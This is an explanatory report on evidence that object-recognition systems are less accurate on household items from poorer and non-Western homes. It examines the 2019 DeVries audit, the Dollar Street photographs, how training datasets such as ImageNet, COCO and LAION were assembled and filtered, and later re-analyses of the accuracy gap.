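# Why object recognition fails on household objects from poorer and non-Western homes

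## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Object recognition software names the things in an image. Photo libraries use it to sort pictures, and visual assistance apps use it to describe surroundings, text or objects to blind and low-vision people. Researchers have found that it makes more mistakes on household items from poor homes, and from countries outside Europe and North America, than on the same kinds of items from richer and Western homes. In an early test at Facebook AI Research, DeVries, Misra and colleagues ran six recognition systems on photographs of household items from 54 countries (*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, 2019).

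Two of those photographs show soap, one from a home in Nepal with an income of $288 a month and the other from a British home with an income of $1,890. Microsoft's Azure service labeled the Nepalese soap as food, cheese, bread, cake and sandwich. The other five systems also put food first. Google's list included "comfort food" and "spam", and Amazon's included "burger". For the British soap, Azure returned toilet, design, art and sink, while IBM's Watson began with "gas tank" and ended with "soap dispenser".

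The British answers were often wrong too. No system answered "soap", and only Watson and a research model trained on a public dataset from Tencent gave "soap dispenser". But most of the answers at least belong in a bathroom, and someone reading them could work out roughly what the photo showed, whereas someone reading the Nepalese list would guess something to eat.

DeVries and colleagues chose these pictures as illustrations, and their second pair, of spices, fits the claim less well. Azure missed the spices in an American home with an income of $4,559 a month (bottle, wall, counter, food), while Watson came close on those in a Filipino home with $262, with "condiment" and "food seasoning". Four pictures cannot show how often a system goes wrong, so the team scored the systems on about 20,000 images. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes under $50 a month than for homes above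 $3,500.

### The claim about blind users

In the same year, Bennett and Keyes, two researchers at the University of Washington, brought this result into the debate about AI and disability. *What is the Point of Fairness?* discusses computer vision as an aid for blind people and cites Microsoft's Seeing AI, a talking camera app from 2017. Bennett and Keyes write that recognition systems are "developed largely in a white, western and middle-class context" and fail on common household objects that are more often found in poor or non-Western surroundings. They argue that building assistive technology around these systems therefore "risks further harm to people already marginalized", both in society at large and among disabled people. The passage is part of a longer argument that fairness is too narrow a goal.

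Bennett and Keyes cite a single source, DeVries and colleagues, for their claim about household objects. It supports some parts of the claim much better than others.

DeVries and colleagues, who knew each home's country and income, found that the systems were less accurate on items from low-income homes and from countries such as Somalia and Burkina Faso. Bennett and Keyes call this "failing to recognize", which is a strong phrase for a drop in the share of correct answers, but they have the direction right.

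The evidence partly supports "Western". DeVries and colleagues also traced where the photographs in three public image collections came from, and found far too few from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to population. Collections like these serve as training data, the labelled or captioned images from which a recognition system learns. But five of the six systems were commercial services, and the study doesn't show what images those companies used for training. The evidence for "middle-class" is more indirect. The income figures describe the homes in the test photographs, so any statement about the class background of the training data, or of the people who built the systems, is inferred from where the systems do well.

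The study did not measure race. Its photographs came from a collection called Dollar Street. *The Dollar Street Dataset*, by Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues, describes a later version that they prepared for machine learning and lists its demographic information as country, region and monthly income. The paper compares it with a collection of face photographs that does record skin type. The experiment does not test the description "white", though it may be a fair one for the setting in which much of this software was developed. A proper test would compare, for example, Black and white households in one country at the same income, which Dollar Street's tags do not allow.

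The statement about harm is a prediction. DeVries and colleagues name aids for visually impaired people as one use of object recognition, but they tested no such aid and recruited no blind participants. To infer harm from their accuracy figures, one has to assume that such aids run on similar systems, that people in the affected homes use them, and that a wrong name harms the user in some way. These assumptions are plausible, but each needs its own evidence.

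### How a system learns to name things

When the dispute began, the usual recognition system was a classifier that chose from a fixed list of labels. The ImageNet challenge, an annual contest that started in 2010, established this approach. The organisers' paper, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), describes 1,000 categories and more than a million photographs from Flickr and other search engines, each with one label that people had checked by hand.

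During training, the software turns a photograph's pixels into a score for every label on a list and compares those scores with the label a person gave. It then adjusts its internal numbers slightly so that the right label would score higher next time. After many rounds, certain patterns of shape, colour and background reliably produce a high score for certain words. This process doesn't teach the software what soap is for. If nearly every example of soap is a pump bottle beside a tap, a pale bar of soap on a plate may look more like the examples of cheese, and "cheese" will then get the higher score. If an object's name isn't on the list, the software can only give it the name of something else.

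A vision-language model learns from images paired with text, so it can match pictures to words outside any fixed list. The best-known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021; the name now also covers other models trained the same way. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, gathered 400 million images from the internet together with their accompanying text. One component of CLIP turns an image into a string of numbers, and another does the same for text. Each training step takes a batch of pairs and moves the numbers for each image closer to those for its own text and further from those for the other texts. Each batch contains 32,768 pairs, so every step involves about a billion mismatched pairings.

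To use CLIP as a classifier, a user lists candidate names, and the model picks the name whose numerical representation is closest to the image's. The user can change the list without retraining the model. On ImageNet's own test, CLIP matched ResNet-50, a standard classifier, without training on any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs that ResNet-50 learned from. But CLIP still depends on which pictures people put online and what they wrote next to them. If few people posted and captioned a certain kind of stove, being able to add its name to the list will not make up for the missing examples.

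Multimodal language models, the chatbot-style systems that accept images and answer in free text, don't need a list of candidates. Some of them contain CLIP. In *See It from My Perspective*, Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) built theirs by joining CLIP's image component to a language model. Free text is harder to mark because the same object can go by many names, so Ananthram and colleagues had a second language model compare each answer with the correct labels and accept a match with any of them.

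### Benchmarks and accuracy@5

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset combined with a metric, which a research community adopts as a shared framework for comparing methods. For object recognition, that means a fixed set of test images with known answers and a rule for counting successes. The test images must be separate from the training data, or a system could do well by memorising the answers. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) includes this separation in its definition of a test set. A benchmark score holds for the kind of image in the set, so a system that scores well on pictures of American kitchens may still do poorly on pictures of kitchens in Nepal.

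DeVries and colleagues measure performance with accuracy@5, the share of images for which at least one of a system's five highest-ranked answers is right. The five-guess rule comes from ImageNet, where each photograph had only one label, although many showed several things. Russakovsky and colleagues allowed five guesses so that a system would not be unfairly penalized for naming, for example, an apple that also appeared in a picture labeled "strawberry".

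ImageNet could check guesses automatically because the systems chose from the same list of categories used to label the images. The commercial services each had their own vocabulary, so DeVries and colleagues asked people to look at each photograph and judge whether any of the five answers matched the Dollar Street label. This gave the judges some discretion. For example, Watson's list for the British soap counts as a success if the judge accepts "soap dispenser", even though Watson's top answer was "gas tank". All the judges lived in the United States, which could favour objects that look familiar there. The team looked into this informally and thought the effect was very small.

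### Where the photographs came from

Dollar Street is a project of Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that produces teaching material about global development. Anna Rosling Rönnlund conceived it to show what daily life looks like at different incomes, not to test software. She had spent years turning public statistics into charts, which made global trends easier to follow but did not show how people live. Dollar Street presents the world as a street on which everyone lives, with the poorest at one end and the richest at the other, and lets visitors look inside the houses.

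A photographer spends up to a day in each home and photographs as many as 135 things, from toothbrushes to the family's favourite shoes. Gapminder used demographic and health surveys to tell photographers what sort of family to look for. The photographers, some professional and some volunteers, then approached families directly, often with the help of a local "fixer" who also gathered details of the household's consumption. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues report that families signed consent forms and received no money and at most a small gift, such as a family portrait. Each photograph carries a functional label, which says what the object is used for, whatever it looks like. This matters for scoring because "refrigerator" may refer to a pot that a family uses to keep food cool.

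DeVries and colleagues used photos from 264 homes. They dropped abstract categories such as "most loved item", which no system could name from a picture, and kept the other 117 categories. The research version that Gaviria Rojas and colleagues released in 2022 is larger, with 38,479 images from 404 homes in 63 countries. The number of images per country is not proportional to population. India has 4,704 images and Canada has 45, while Colombia has more than China. The collection is varied, but it is not a random sample of the world's homes, and a country's score may be based on only a few families.

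The income figures measure consumption more than pay, so the rice that a family grows and eats counts towards its total. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2023), a later study of vision-language models, describes the figure as a year's consumption expressed per month. Gapminder divides the total by a number of "adult equivalents", because a family of three does not need three times the housing or electricity of a person living alone. The head of the household counts as 1, each further adult as 0.5 and each child as 0.3, according to Gapminder's *How the Household's Incomes on Dollar Street are calculated*. Two adults and a child make 1.8, so if they consume $900 a month between them, their figure is $500. Finally, Gapminder adjusts for what money buys in each country, using estimates from 2011.

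Families reported the amounts to the photographer, and Gapminder sometimes corrected them based on the pictures. For instance, it does not list a family with a car below $240 a month. Gapminder warns that the true figure could easily be 25% higher or lower, so the Nepalese home's $288 could be $216 or $360, and that estimates for poorer homes are even less accurate. An error of that size matters little in a comparison of homes under $50 with homes above $3,500, but it makes small differences between neighbouring income groups hard to trust.

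### Western, rich, or both

DeVries and colleagues write of "non-Western countries" without saying which they mean. Ananthram and colleagues define the West as North America and Western Europe, which in their Dollar Street tests means the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and seven countries of continental Europe. They call their labels a convenient shorthand and treat a photograph's location as a stand-in for culture. In *WEIRD FAccTs*, a study of whom AI fairness researchers recruit as participants, Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) use the political scientist Samuel Huntington's division of the world by history, religion and language. In their version, every member of the European Union is Western. Romania, which has homes in Dollar Street, is therefore Western in their study but missing from Ananthram and colleagues' list.

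None of these definitions is about money, although the West is on average rich. Septiandri and colleagues point out that Japan, South Korea, Chile and Argentina are rich but fall outside the West. Every Western country also has poor households. Gapminder started Dollar Street from the view that income explains much of what people attribute to culture, and says of its photographs that people at the same income level live in similar ways, "independently of their culture or religion". If that is right, some of the apparent gap between Western and non-Western homes is a gap between rich and poor ones. DeVries and colleagues repeated their analysis on the photographs from India alone, which rules out differences between countries, and accuracy still tended to rise with income.

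## How were the datasets built, and what did they leave out?

Many recognition systems in the 2010s learned from ImageNet, COCO and Open Images, three public collections of photographs. Their builders chose a list of categories, gathered pictures from the web, threw out the unsuitable ones and paid people to check or add labels. The order of these steps varied, but any of them could exclude objects from poor or non-Western homes.

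### Choosing the categories

ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, an English database that arranges groups of synonyms in a hierarchy, from "animal" down to individual dog breeds. By 2014 the full collection held 14 million images in 21,841 categories. For the annual contest, Russakovsky and colleagues first drew 1,000 of these categories at random and removed any that seemed too obscure. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test fine distinctions. From then on, 120 of the 1,000 categories were kinds of dog.

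In *Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures*, Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues (2021) matched the ImageNet contest's categories to Wikipedia pages and found that most had a page in 30 languages or fewer. They also asked five native speakers each of Indonesian, Swahili, Tamil, Turkish and Mandarin Chinese to name things that are common where their language is spoken, and kept those that at least two speakers named. Of the resulting 454 concepts, 21.1% have no entry in WordNet, ranging from 8.0% for Swahili to 30.2% for Tamil. Most of the concepts do have an English entry, so missing words account for only part of what ImageNet lacks. The contest also used fewer than one in twenty of ImageNet's categories, which left out many things that have an English name.

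For *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) wanted object categories that a four-year-old would recognise. They combined the categories of an older benchmark with frequent words for visible things, and asked several children aged four to eight to name every object they saw indoors and outdoors. This gave 272 candidates. The researchers, who worked at American universities and companies, scored each candidate for how common, useful and distinct it was. They also dropped categories for which they would struggle to collect 5,000 examples, and ended with 91. The 5,000-example rule excludes objects that are rare online, even if they are common in people's homes.

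Kuznetsova, Rom and colleagues (2018) describe Google's Open Images dataset in *The Open Images Dataset V4*. They gathered the pictures without a list of categories, then labeled them using 19,794 categories from JFT, a dataset that Google keeps for internal use.

### Searching for pictures

ImageNet's builders sent the synonyms for each category to several image search engines. Because each engine returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, they added longer versions ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. The translations make ImageNet a slight exception to DeVries and colleagues' description of most public datasets as built from English words. But each translated query started from an English category, and none of those four languages is widely spoken in Africa or South Asia.

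DeVries and colleagues searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for English nouns and then for their Hindi translations, to see what an English query misses. The two sets of results looked clearly different. Even when two languages have a word for the same thing, people post different pictures under it. Indian weddings, for example, don't look like American ones. DeVries and colleagues add that some clothing styles, cultural events and household items have no English name, so no English query would find them. Their Hindi comparison consists of sample results, which illustrate how English queries miss pictures but can't be used to estimate how many.

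Lin and colleagues also used Flickr to build COCO. They wanted everyday scenes, but a search for one object tends to return a tidy picture with the object large and in the centre. They therefore searched for pairs, such as "dog + car", and got more natural photographs, though still only ones that Flickr users had taken and tagged.

For Open Images, Kuznetsova and colleagues started with every Flickr photograph that carried a certain free-reuse licence in November 2015. They removed near-duplicates, inappropriate pictures and any that also appeared elsewhere on the web. Because they didn't use search words to collect the photographs, they avoided the bias that search words introduce, but the selection still depended on who used Flickr and who chose that licence.

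### Checking and labelling

Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that only about a tenth of image search results are good enough to use. ImageNet's builders paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to sort the results. The workers read a definition of the category, with a link to Wikipedia, and marked the pictures that showed it. At least ten people voted on a first batch for each category, and the builders used those votes to decide how much agreement to require for the rest.

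In a later check of the full collection, 99.7% of the accepted images were correct. That figure doesn't count good images that the workers rejected. Someone who has just read a definition of "refrigerator" might well reject the cooling pots that Dollar Street labels as refrigerators. ImageNet's builders also discarded images on which the voters could not agree, and Liu and colleagues note that some of those disagreements may have reflected real differences between cultures. Nobody can now tell how many images were excluded in these ways.

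Open Images has 19,794 possible labels, too many for people to check against every photograph. Kuznetsova and colleagues instead used image classifiers to propose labels and asked people only to confirm or reject them. For the test images, people saw a label only if a classifier had given it a score above 0.5. For the training images, the team deliberately included some lower-scoring proposals, which gave unusual objects a better chance of being labeled. But all these classifiers had been trained on JFT. If they had not learned what a certain kind of stove looks like, people were less likely to be asked whether a picture of one showed a stove, and the new dataset could lack that label as a result.

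Researchers know little about who labelled the images. Russakovsky and colleagues mention Mechanical Turk's "global user base", but Liu and colleagues found no information on the language or culture of ImageNet's labellers and saw no reason to think they represented the world. Kuznetsova and colleagues say that Open Images used trained annotators inside Google and internet users on a crowdsourcing platform, but don't give their countries. The annotators seem to have come from several, because when the team asked for a box around each "human hand", those in some parts of the world included the whole arm. The team treated this as a common mistake and showed annotators an example of it before they started. Datasets need consistent labels, but the team sought consistency by adopting one culture's idea of a hand.

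### Where the pictures came from

ImageNet and Open Images do not record where each photograph was taken, so Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *No Classification without Representation*, estimated this from the text around the pictures and information about their web addresses. They could assign a country to about 2 million of the 9 million images in Open Images. More than 32% of those came from the United States, and 60% came from the six most represented countries, all in North America and Europe. China accounted for 1% and India for 2%, although each has more than a sixth of the world's people. They could place a smaller proportion of ImageNet's 14 million images. Of the images they placed, about 45% were from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India.

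Shankar and colleagues then tested two ready-made classifiers of the same design, one trained on each dataset, on pictures from other places. For the first test, they asked paid helpers in Hyderabad, India, to find web images of given categories from a community the helpers identified with. The helpers had trouble finding any for some categories, such as "infielder", a baseball position. Both classifiers gave the correct label a far lower probability for the helpers' pictures of bridegrooms than for those in the standard test sets. The ImageNet classifier often labelled the helpers' bridegrooms as chain mail, a kind of armour.

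A second test used web images from 15 countries. Photos of American bridegrooms mostly scored high, while scores for photos of bridegrooms from Ethiopia and Pakistan were spread from low to high. Scores for some other categories were similar across countries.

These tests concentrated on people, so they provide little direct evidence about objects such as soap or stoves. They may also have understated the problem, because the team selected the web images with an image classifier, which would have excluded any bridegroom it failed to recognize. The team did not retrain either classifier on a more balanced collection, so the results show a difference between places but do not prove that the datasets' geography caused it.

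DeVries and colleagues checked the geography another way and added a third dataset, COCO. They queried Flickr for the location of every image that came from the site and compared the resulting maps with a map of world population. All three datasets had the same thin coverage of Africa, India, China and South-East Asia described above.

Both studies could place only images with location data. Shankar and colleagues had none for about 7 million photographs in Open Images, so the American share of the whole collection could in principle be anything from 7%, if none of those were American, to 85%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, and the two studies found the same pattern using different location data, so the ranking of regions is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. Neither count shows whether the American or Indian photographs came from rich homes or poor ones.

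### Collections taken from the whole web

Vision-language models need far more pictures than people can label by hand, so software builds the open datasets for them from an archive of web pages. It copies each image together with its alt text, the description that a website attaches to a picture mainly for people who use screen readers, and skips images that have none. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt text. Many site owners also write alt text to rank higher in search engines, whether or not it describes the picture well.

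According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI built CLIP's dataset by looking for image-text pairs whose text matched one of about 500,000 queries, keeping up to 20,000 pairs for each. OpenAI has not released this dataset, and outside researchers mostly study open substitutes. The best known is LAION, which has up to 5.85 billion pairs.

Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, used captions to work out which countries the pictures in three such collections came from: the English part of Re-LAION (a cleaned-up LAION), DataComp1B and CC12M. They chose 20 things found all over the world, among them houses, kitchens, toilets, roads and flags, and took up to a million captions for each thing from each collection. They used Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract any place name from a caption. They then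 looked up the ten closest matches in GeoNames, a public database of places, and used Gemini to choose a country based on those matches. The look-up helps with names such as Cambridge, which could be in Britain or the United States. A separate classifier then removed pictures that did not show the thing itself, such as a photograph of people whose caption mentioned their house.

The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the captions that named a place. Africa, with nearly a fifth of the world's people, had 3.8%, and South America had 1.8%. The three collections are similar, sharing 12 of their 15 leading countries. The following table gives the percentage share that Basu and colleagues report for each continent, averaged over the things they studied. The last column covers Re-LAION's Spanish captions.

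| Continent | Re-LAION, English | DataComp1B | CC12M | Re-LAION, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 42.8 | 33.6 | 36.9 | 18.0 |
| Europe | 30.8 | 39.2 | 28.6 | 40.9 |
| Asia | 16.7 | 17.4 | 22.0 | 11.0 |
| Oceania | 4.4 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 1.3 |
| Africa | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| South America | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 26.4 |

The regions that captions mention depend heavily on the language. South America's share is about sixteen times larger in the Spanish captions than in the English ones, and 92.6% of the Hindi captions that name a place refer to Asia. The study also included Greek and Japanese, but no language spoken mainly in Africa.

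In Re-LAION, the number of images from a country closely follows the total size of its economy, with a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation is only 0.22 with income per person and 0.26 with population. Basu and colleagues conclude that wealthier countries appear more often, but their figures support only the narrower claim that countries with large economies do. A small rich country may not be well represented. For houses, even the correlation with the size of the economy is weak, at 0.28.

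For eight of the 20 things, the team could also compare each country's share of the images with its real-world share. They called a country under-represented if its share of the images was less than two-thirds of its real-world share. By that standard, Re-LAION has too few images of houses from 47.5% of countries. Across the eight things, the United States was consistently over-represented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often under-represented.

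The method makes few mistakes. On 5,000 LAION captions that the researchers labelled by hand, 91% of the countries it assigned were correct, and it found 93% of the countries it should have found. It did about as well on Wikipedia sentences about ten countries with small economies, including Yemen and Botswana. Its errors therefore don't seem to be concentrated in such countries, although Wikipedia sentences are easier to read than web captions.

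A bigger problem is that between 55% and 58% of the English captions name no place, and the share is much higher for the inside of a home. In Re-LAION, only 16.8% of hotel captions lack a location, against 80.3% for bedrooms, 83.0% for kitchens and 87.9% for toilets. Evidence about location is therefore scarcest for the kind of picture that matters for household objects. Of the kitchens that Basu and colleagues could place, 92.8% came from 15 countries, the highest concentration for any of the 20 things. But a caption may name a place because someone is selling something there, as in one of their examples, "Kitchen Countertop Suppliers Calgary". If such advertisements are common, the located kitchens may not represent the rest.

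It is often hard to tell from a picture alone which country it was taken in. Predictions from GeoCLIP, a model that estimates where a photo was taken, matched the country derived from the caption for 60% of hill photos but only 20% of kitchen photos.

The number of images also doesn't show how varied they are. Basu and colleagues calculated the effective number of distinct images in each country's set, giving little weight to near-repeats. The average was 16.4 for shops but 4.6 each for kitchens and bedrooms. They measured similarity with CLIP, so the result may miss differences that CLIP does not detect.

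### What automatic filters remove

Many captions in raw web data have nothing to do with the picture. To remove these mismatches, the builders of LAION and DataComp used CLIP to score how well each image matched its text, and discarded every pair below a cut-off. Hong and colleagues repeated this step on 12.8 million pairs from DataComp's raw pool, keeping the top 30% as the original builders had done.

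English captions passed the filter 48% of the time. They made up 35.5% of the text in a sample of the raw pool, so their share after filtering would be about 57%. Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese had the next-highest pass rates. The filter also removed more material from websites with non-Western country endings, from servers outside the West and from non-Western news sites. Places that were scarce in the raw pool generally became scarcer after filtering.

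Much of this is an effect of language. CLIP learned from English text and is bad at scoring text in other languages. When Hong and colleagues looked only at English captions, the difference between Western and non-Western countries was smaller, though it remained in some comparisons. They also warn that the pass rates don't prove CLIP gives pictures lower scores because of where they come from, since websites in some countries may have better alt text. The results don't follow race in any simple way. Among pictures of single faces, the filter kept a larger share of those that CLIP grouped with portraits of Black people than of those it grouped with portraits of white people.

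Stock-photo sites and online shops had some of the highest pass rates, so the filtering probably favours catalogue pictures of new household goods over snapshots of goods in people's kitchens.

Web images have no income labels, so Hong and colleagues could not test whether the filter removes more pictures of poor homes. It probably does, because *Bridging the Digital Divide* found that CLIP gives lower matching scores to Dollar Street photographs from poorer homes, and a fixed cut-off would remove more of those.

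Builders keep using the filter because it improves the resulting models' scores on standard benchmarks, and they set its cut-off where those scores are highest. ImageNet is prominent among these benchmarks, so its 1,000 categories, which came from an English database and include 120 kinds of dog, still influence which web pictures count as good training data.

Many teams apply a simpler rule and keep only pairs with English captions. This rule discards a sharp photograph of a Nepalese kitchen if its caption is in Nepali, even if the caption is accurate. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the influential models CLIP, ALIGN and SigLIP were all trained on data filtered this way, and that other researchers commonly apply the same filter to LAION and DataComp. In the paper's experiments, this filtering lowered accuracy most for poorer households.

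A larger collection doesn't remove the problem. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind observed that quality filters, including CLIP-based ones, may reduce cultural diversity even in a collection of 100 billion examples.

Some dataset builders now also filter images by visual appeal. *MONET* (2026) describes an open dataset for training image generators that keeps 46.3 million of the 2.1 billion English image-text pairs in LAION. Among other steps, its builders removed pictures with a low "aesthetic score", a rating of visual appeal. A dim photograph of a bare kitchen might well score low, though that is a guess.

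### What companies have disclosed

Outsiders know little about the data behind commercial systems. DeVries and colleagues tested one such system, Google Cloud Vision, in 2019. According to Kuznetsova and colleagues, the classifier available through it was trained on JFT, a dataset of more than 300 million images. JFT is internal to Google, so nobody outside the company can count the countries its images come from.

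OpenAI has similarly disclosed only part of how it collected CLIP's training data. It outlined its search method, but Hong and colleagues note that it has not formally described how it filtered the results. They also could not establish whether OpenAI uses a CLIP-style filter for its other training data.

Outside researchers know somewhat more about models trained on public collections. Basu and colleagues profiled datasets that, they say, developers commonly use for multimodal language models such as Qwen-VL. They expect closed datasets, such as those used for the image generators DALL·E and Imagen, to overlap somewhat with these in material and methods, but cannot say how far their findings apply. A company may have paid for more varied photographs, or it may have filtered out most of the non-English web. As long as it keeps its data private, outside researchers can only test the finished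 model on photographs whose origin they know.

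## How much worse is recognition in poorer and non-Western homes?

DeVries and colleagues tested the versions of commercial object-recognition systems on sale in February 2019, using photographs whose origin they knew. Companies have long since replaced those versions, so the results are out of date, but they remain the usual starting point for work on the recognition gap.

### The 2019 audit

Five of the six systems were cloud services that label customers' pictures: Microsoft Azure, Clarifai, Google Cloud Vision, Amazon Rekognition and IBM Watson. The sixth was a classifier trained only on a public Tencent dataset. Its top prediction was correct for 78.8% of ImageNet's validation photographs, which made it a strong model at the time.

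The test set contained 20,455 Dollar Street photographs in 117 categories, such as alcoholic drinks and wrist watches. The team sorted the photographs by household income into groups of about 2,372 images each. People judged the systems' answers, and the team averaged accuracy@5 over the six systems.

DeVries and colleagues tested six object-recognition systems and found that all of them were less accurate on household items from homes with incomes below $50 a month than on those from homes with incomes above $3,500. The gap was about 10 percentage points, though it varied by system and was larger for some. The gap between countries was wider, with accuracy around 15 to 20 points higher for items from the United States than for those from Somalia or Burkina Faso.

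DeVries and colleagues make a slip in their paper's introduction, where they write that the "error rate" is about 10% lower for the poorest homes than for the richest. That would mean the systems worked better for the poor. Their results section and charts make clear that they mean accuracy is lower.

They also don't say whether the income gap of approximately 10% is in percentage points, though they call the country gap an absolute difference. Percentage points are the more natural reading, but a relative drop would give a similar result. If accuracy in the richest homes were 80%, a drop of 10 points would leave 70%, while a drop of a tenth would leave 72%.

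The two published versions of the paper by DeVries and colleagues differ slightly on the accuracy gap between countries. Both introductions put it at 15 to 20 percentage points. Both results sections report about 15 points, but the workshop version gives that figure for Amazon Rekognition alone, while the other gives it for the systems in general.

Facebook's researchers also tested Facebook's own system, which is not one of the six, and found comparable results by country. Facebook AI's (2019) blog post about the study reported that this system's accuracy varied by roughly 20 percent between income groups, and that systems in general did 10 to 20 percent better on the wealthiest homes than on the least wealthy. VentureBeat's *Major object recognition systems favor people with more money* describes the 20 percent differently, as the gap between an American home with an income above $3,500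 and a home with an income under $50 in a country like Somalia. That comparison changes both income and country. A Facebook spokesperson declined to give VentureBeat figures for the other companies, so readers could not tell which service's accuracy varied most.

Some categories had much larger gaps than the average. DeVries and colleagues show the twenty categories with the widest gaps between the richest and poorest groups, from about 22 to 38 points. Many are rooms, such as kitchens, bathrooms and living rooms, but the twenty also include beds, stoves, refrigerators, toilets and shampoo. Soap is not among them, although the paper's opening illustration is two pictures of soap.

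These category figures are much less reliable than the overall result. An average category has only about 20 photographs in each income group, so four or five pictures can move its score by more than 20 points. Picking the twenty widest gaps out of 117 also favours categories where chance has enlarged the difference. A few categories, such as refrigerators, have functional labels.

### Few homes, and poverty mixed up with place

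The 20,455 photographs came from only 264 homes, or about 77 per home, so an income group of 2,372 photographs represents about 30 homes. The chart of the main result shows how much the six systems differed, but not how much the result might change with a different set of families.

Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues raised this problem in *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022), which analysed a similar version of Dollar Street with 289 homes. Photographs from one home tend to look more alike than photographs from different homes, so a thousand photographs of ten kitchens provide less information than one photograph each of a thousand kitchens. They therefore scored each home first and then averaged those scores. They also merged the countries into four regions, because single countries had too few homes for meaningful confidence intervals,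 which show how far chance could have shifted a result.

The 2022 release of Dollar Street has 52 photographs from Somalia, fewer than it has for an average home. The 2019 audit used an earlier version, which may have had a different number, but its Somali result could easily come from a single family's house. The results for Burkina Faso, with 528 photographs in the 2022 release, and the United States, with 1,794, are more reliable.

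Using homes rather than photos as the unit of analysis, Goyal and colleagues found a gap of about 25 points between low-income and high-income homes, and about 20 points between homes in Africa and Europe. These results make it unlikely that a few heavily photographed homes produced the gap reported in 2019. They do not correct the 2019 figures, because the study tested different models and matched the answers to ImageNet categories.

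They also counted the homes in each region by income level. Of the 63 African homes, 37 were in the low group ($27 to $90 a month) and only three were in the high group ($1,700 a month or more). Of the 34 European homes, none were in the low group and 17 were in the high group. Comparing Africa with Europe in Dollar Street therefore largely means comparing poor homes with rich ones.

DeVries and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that accuracy rose with income even within India. They concluded that income and location both play a part. The Indian analysis used 2,221 photographs in income groups of about 200. At 77 photographs per home, each group represents only two or three homes, so the analysis can indicate the direction of the effect but not its size. The team did not report a comparison of homes with the same income in different countries, so their evidence for a separate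 effect of location is weaker.

DeVries and colleagues say "external constraints" led them to recruit judges only in the United States, and they give no numbers for the informal check that reassured them about bias. This is a smaller concern because later researchers found a gap without using judges.

### The 2022 release of Dollar Street

One such test accompanied the research version of Dollar Street, which Gaviria Rojas and colleagues published in 2022 and which covers 63 countries. Papers on Dollar Street give different numbers of countries, mainly because the collection keeps growing. Photography began in 2014 and continues, according to the release's documentation, *Dollar Street Dataset NeurIPS 2022 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Submission Supplementary Materials* (2022).

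DeVries and colleagues used an early version with 264 homes in 54 countries. Facebook AI's post gives 50 countries for the same homes, which may be a rounded figure. For the 2022 release, Gaviria Rojas and colleagues took a later version and removed photographs with incomplete records or with consent forms that predated newer privacy rules. The public website was larger still, with 430 families in 66 countries according to *Predicting Economic Welfare with Images on Wealth* (2022). Some later papers mix the versions. For example, *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) gives the image total of the 2022 release but the 54 countries of the early version.

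Gaviria Rojas and colleagues matched 96 of Dollar Street's topics to ImageNet categories, partly with software and partly by hand. This left 21,536 photographs, which they divided into four groups by income and ran through seven kinds of ready-made classifier. They counted a photograph as a success if the category matched to its topic was among the classifier's top five predictions.

Average accuracy@5 was 18.0% for homes with incomes of $27 to $200 a month, 34.1% for $200 to $684, 44.7% for $685 to $1,997, and 57.4% for homes above that. All seven classifiers did better with each step up in income.

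The top and bottom groups differ by 39 points, almost four times the gap in the 2019 audit, even though these groups are less extreme. The bottom group includes homes with up to $200 a month, and the top group starts at $1,998.

Strict scoring probably explains part of this. A human judge can accept "soap dispenser" for a picture of soap, but automatic scoring accepts only the categories that the researchers chose in advance. Some Dollar Street labels are also almost impossible to guess. If a family cleans its teeth with bare hands, a photograph of a hand may be labeled "toothbrush". Any such pictures in the test would count as errors, mostly in poor homes. The classifiers were different too, and some were small, such as SqueezeNet and MobileNet. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues suggest that scores were low even for rich homes also because Dollar Street's photographs are more varied than the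 ones these classifiers had learned from. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations, so the 39 points are an unreliable guide to how much more often an app would be wrong in a poor home.

The team also fine-tuned one of the classifiers, a ResNet, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They made 15 passes through the Dollar Street training photographs. No family's pictures appeared in both the training and test sets, so the model could not score well by memorizing a particular home. Its accuracy@5 averaged 75.0% and was about the same in all four income groups.

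This result is evidence against the explanation that the gap exists because photographs from poor homes are too dark or cluttered for software to recognise what they show. If that were the reason, more training would not have brought their scores level with the rest. But the classifier may have learned both what the objects look like and how Dollar Street uses its labels, and only the first would help someone who wants to know what is on a shelf.

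Reports differ on the size of the improvement. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues report gains of up to 65%, while MLCommons, the non-profit that hosts the dataset, announced a 50% improvement for lower-income households. A rise from the poorest group's average of 18.0% to 75.0% would be a gain of 57 percentage points. The published figures probably start from different baselines.

### Photographs commissioned by region

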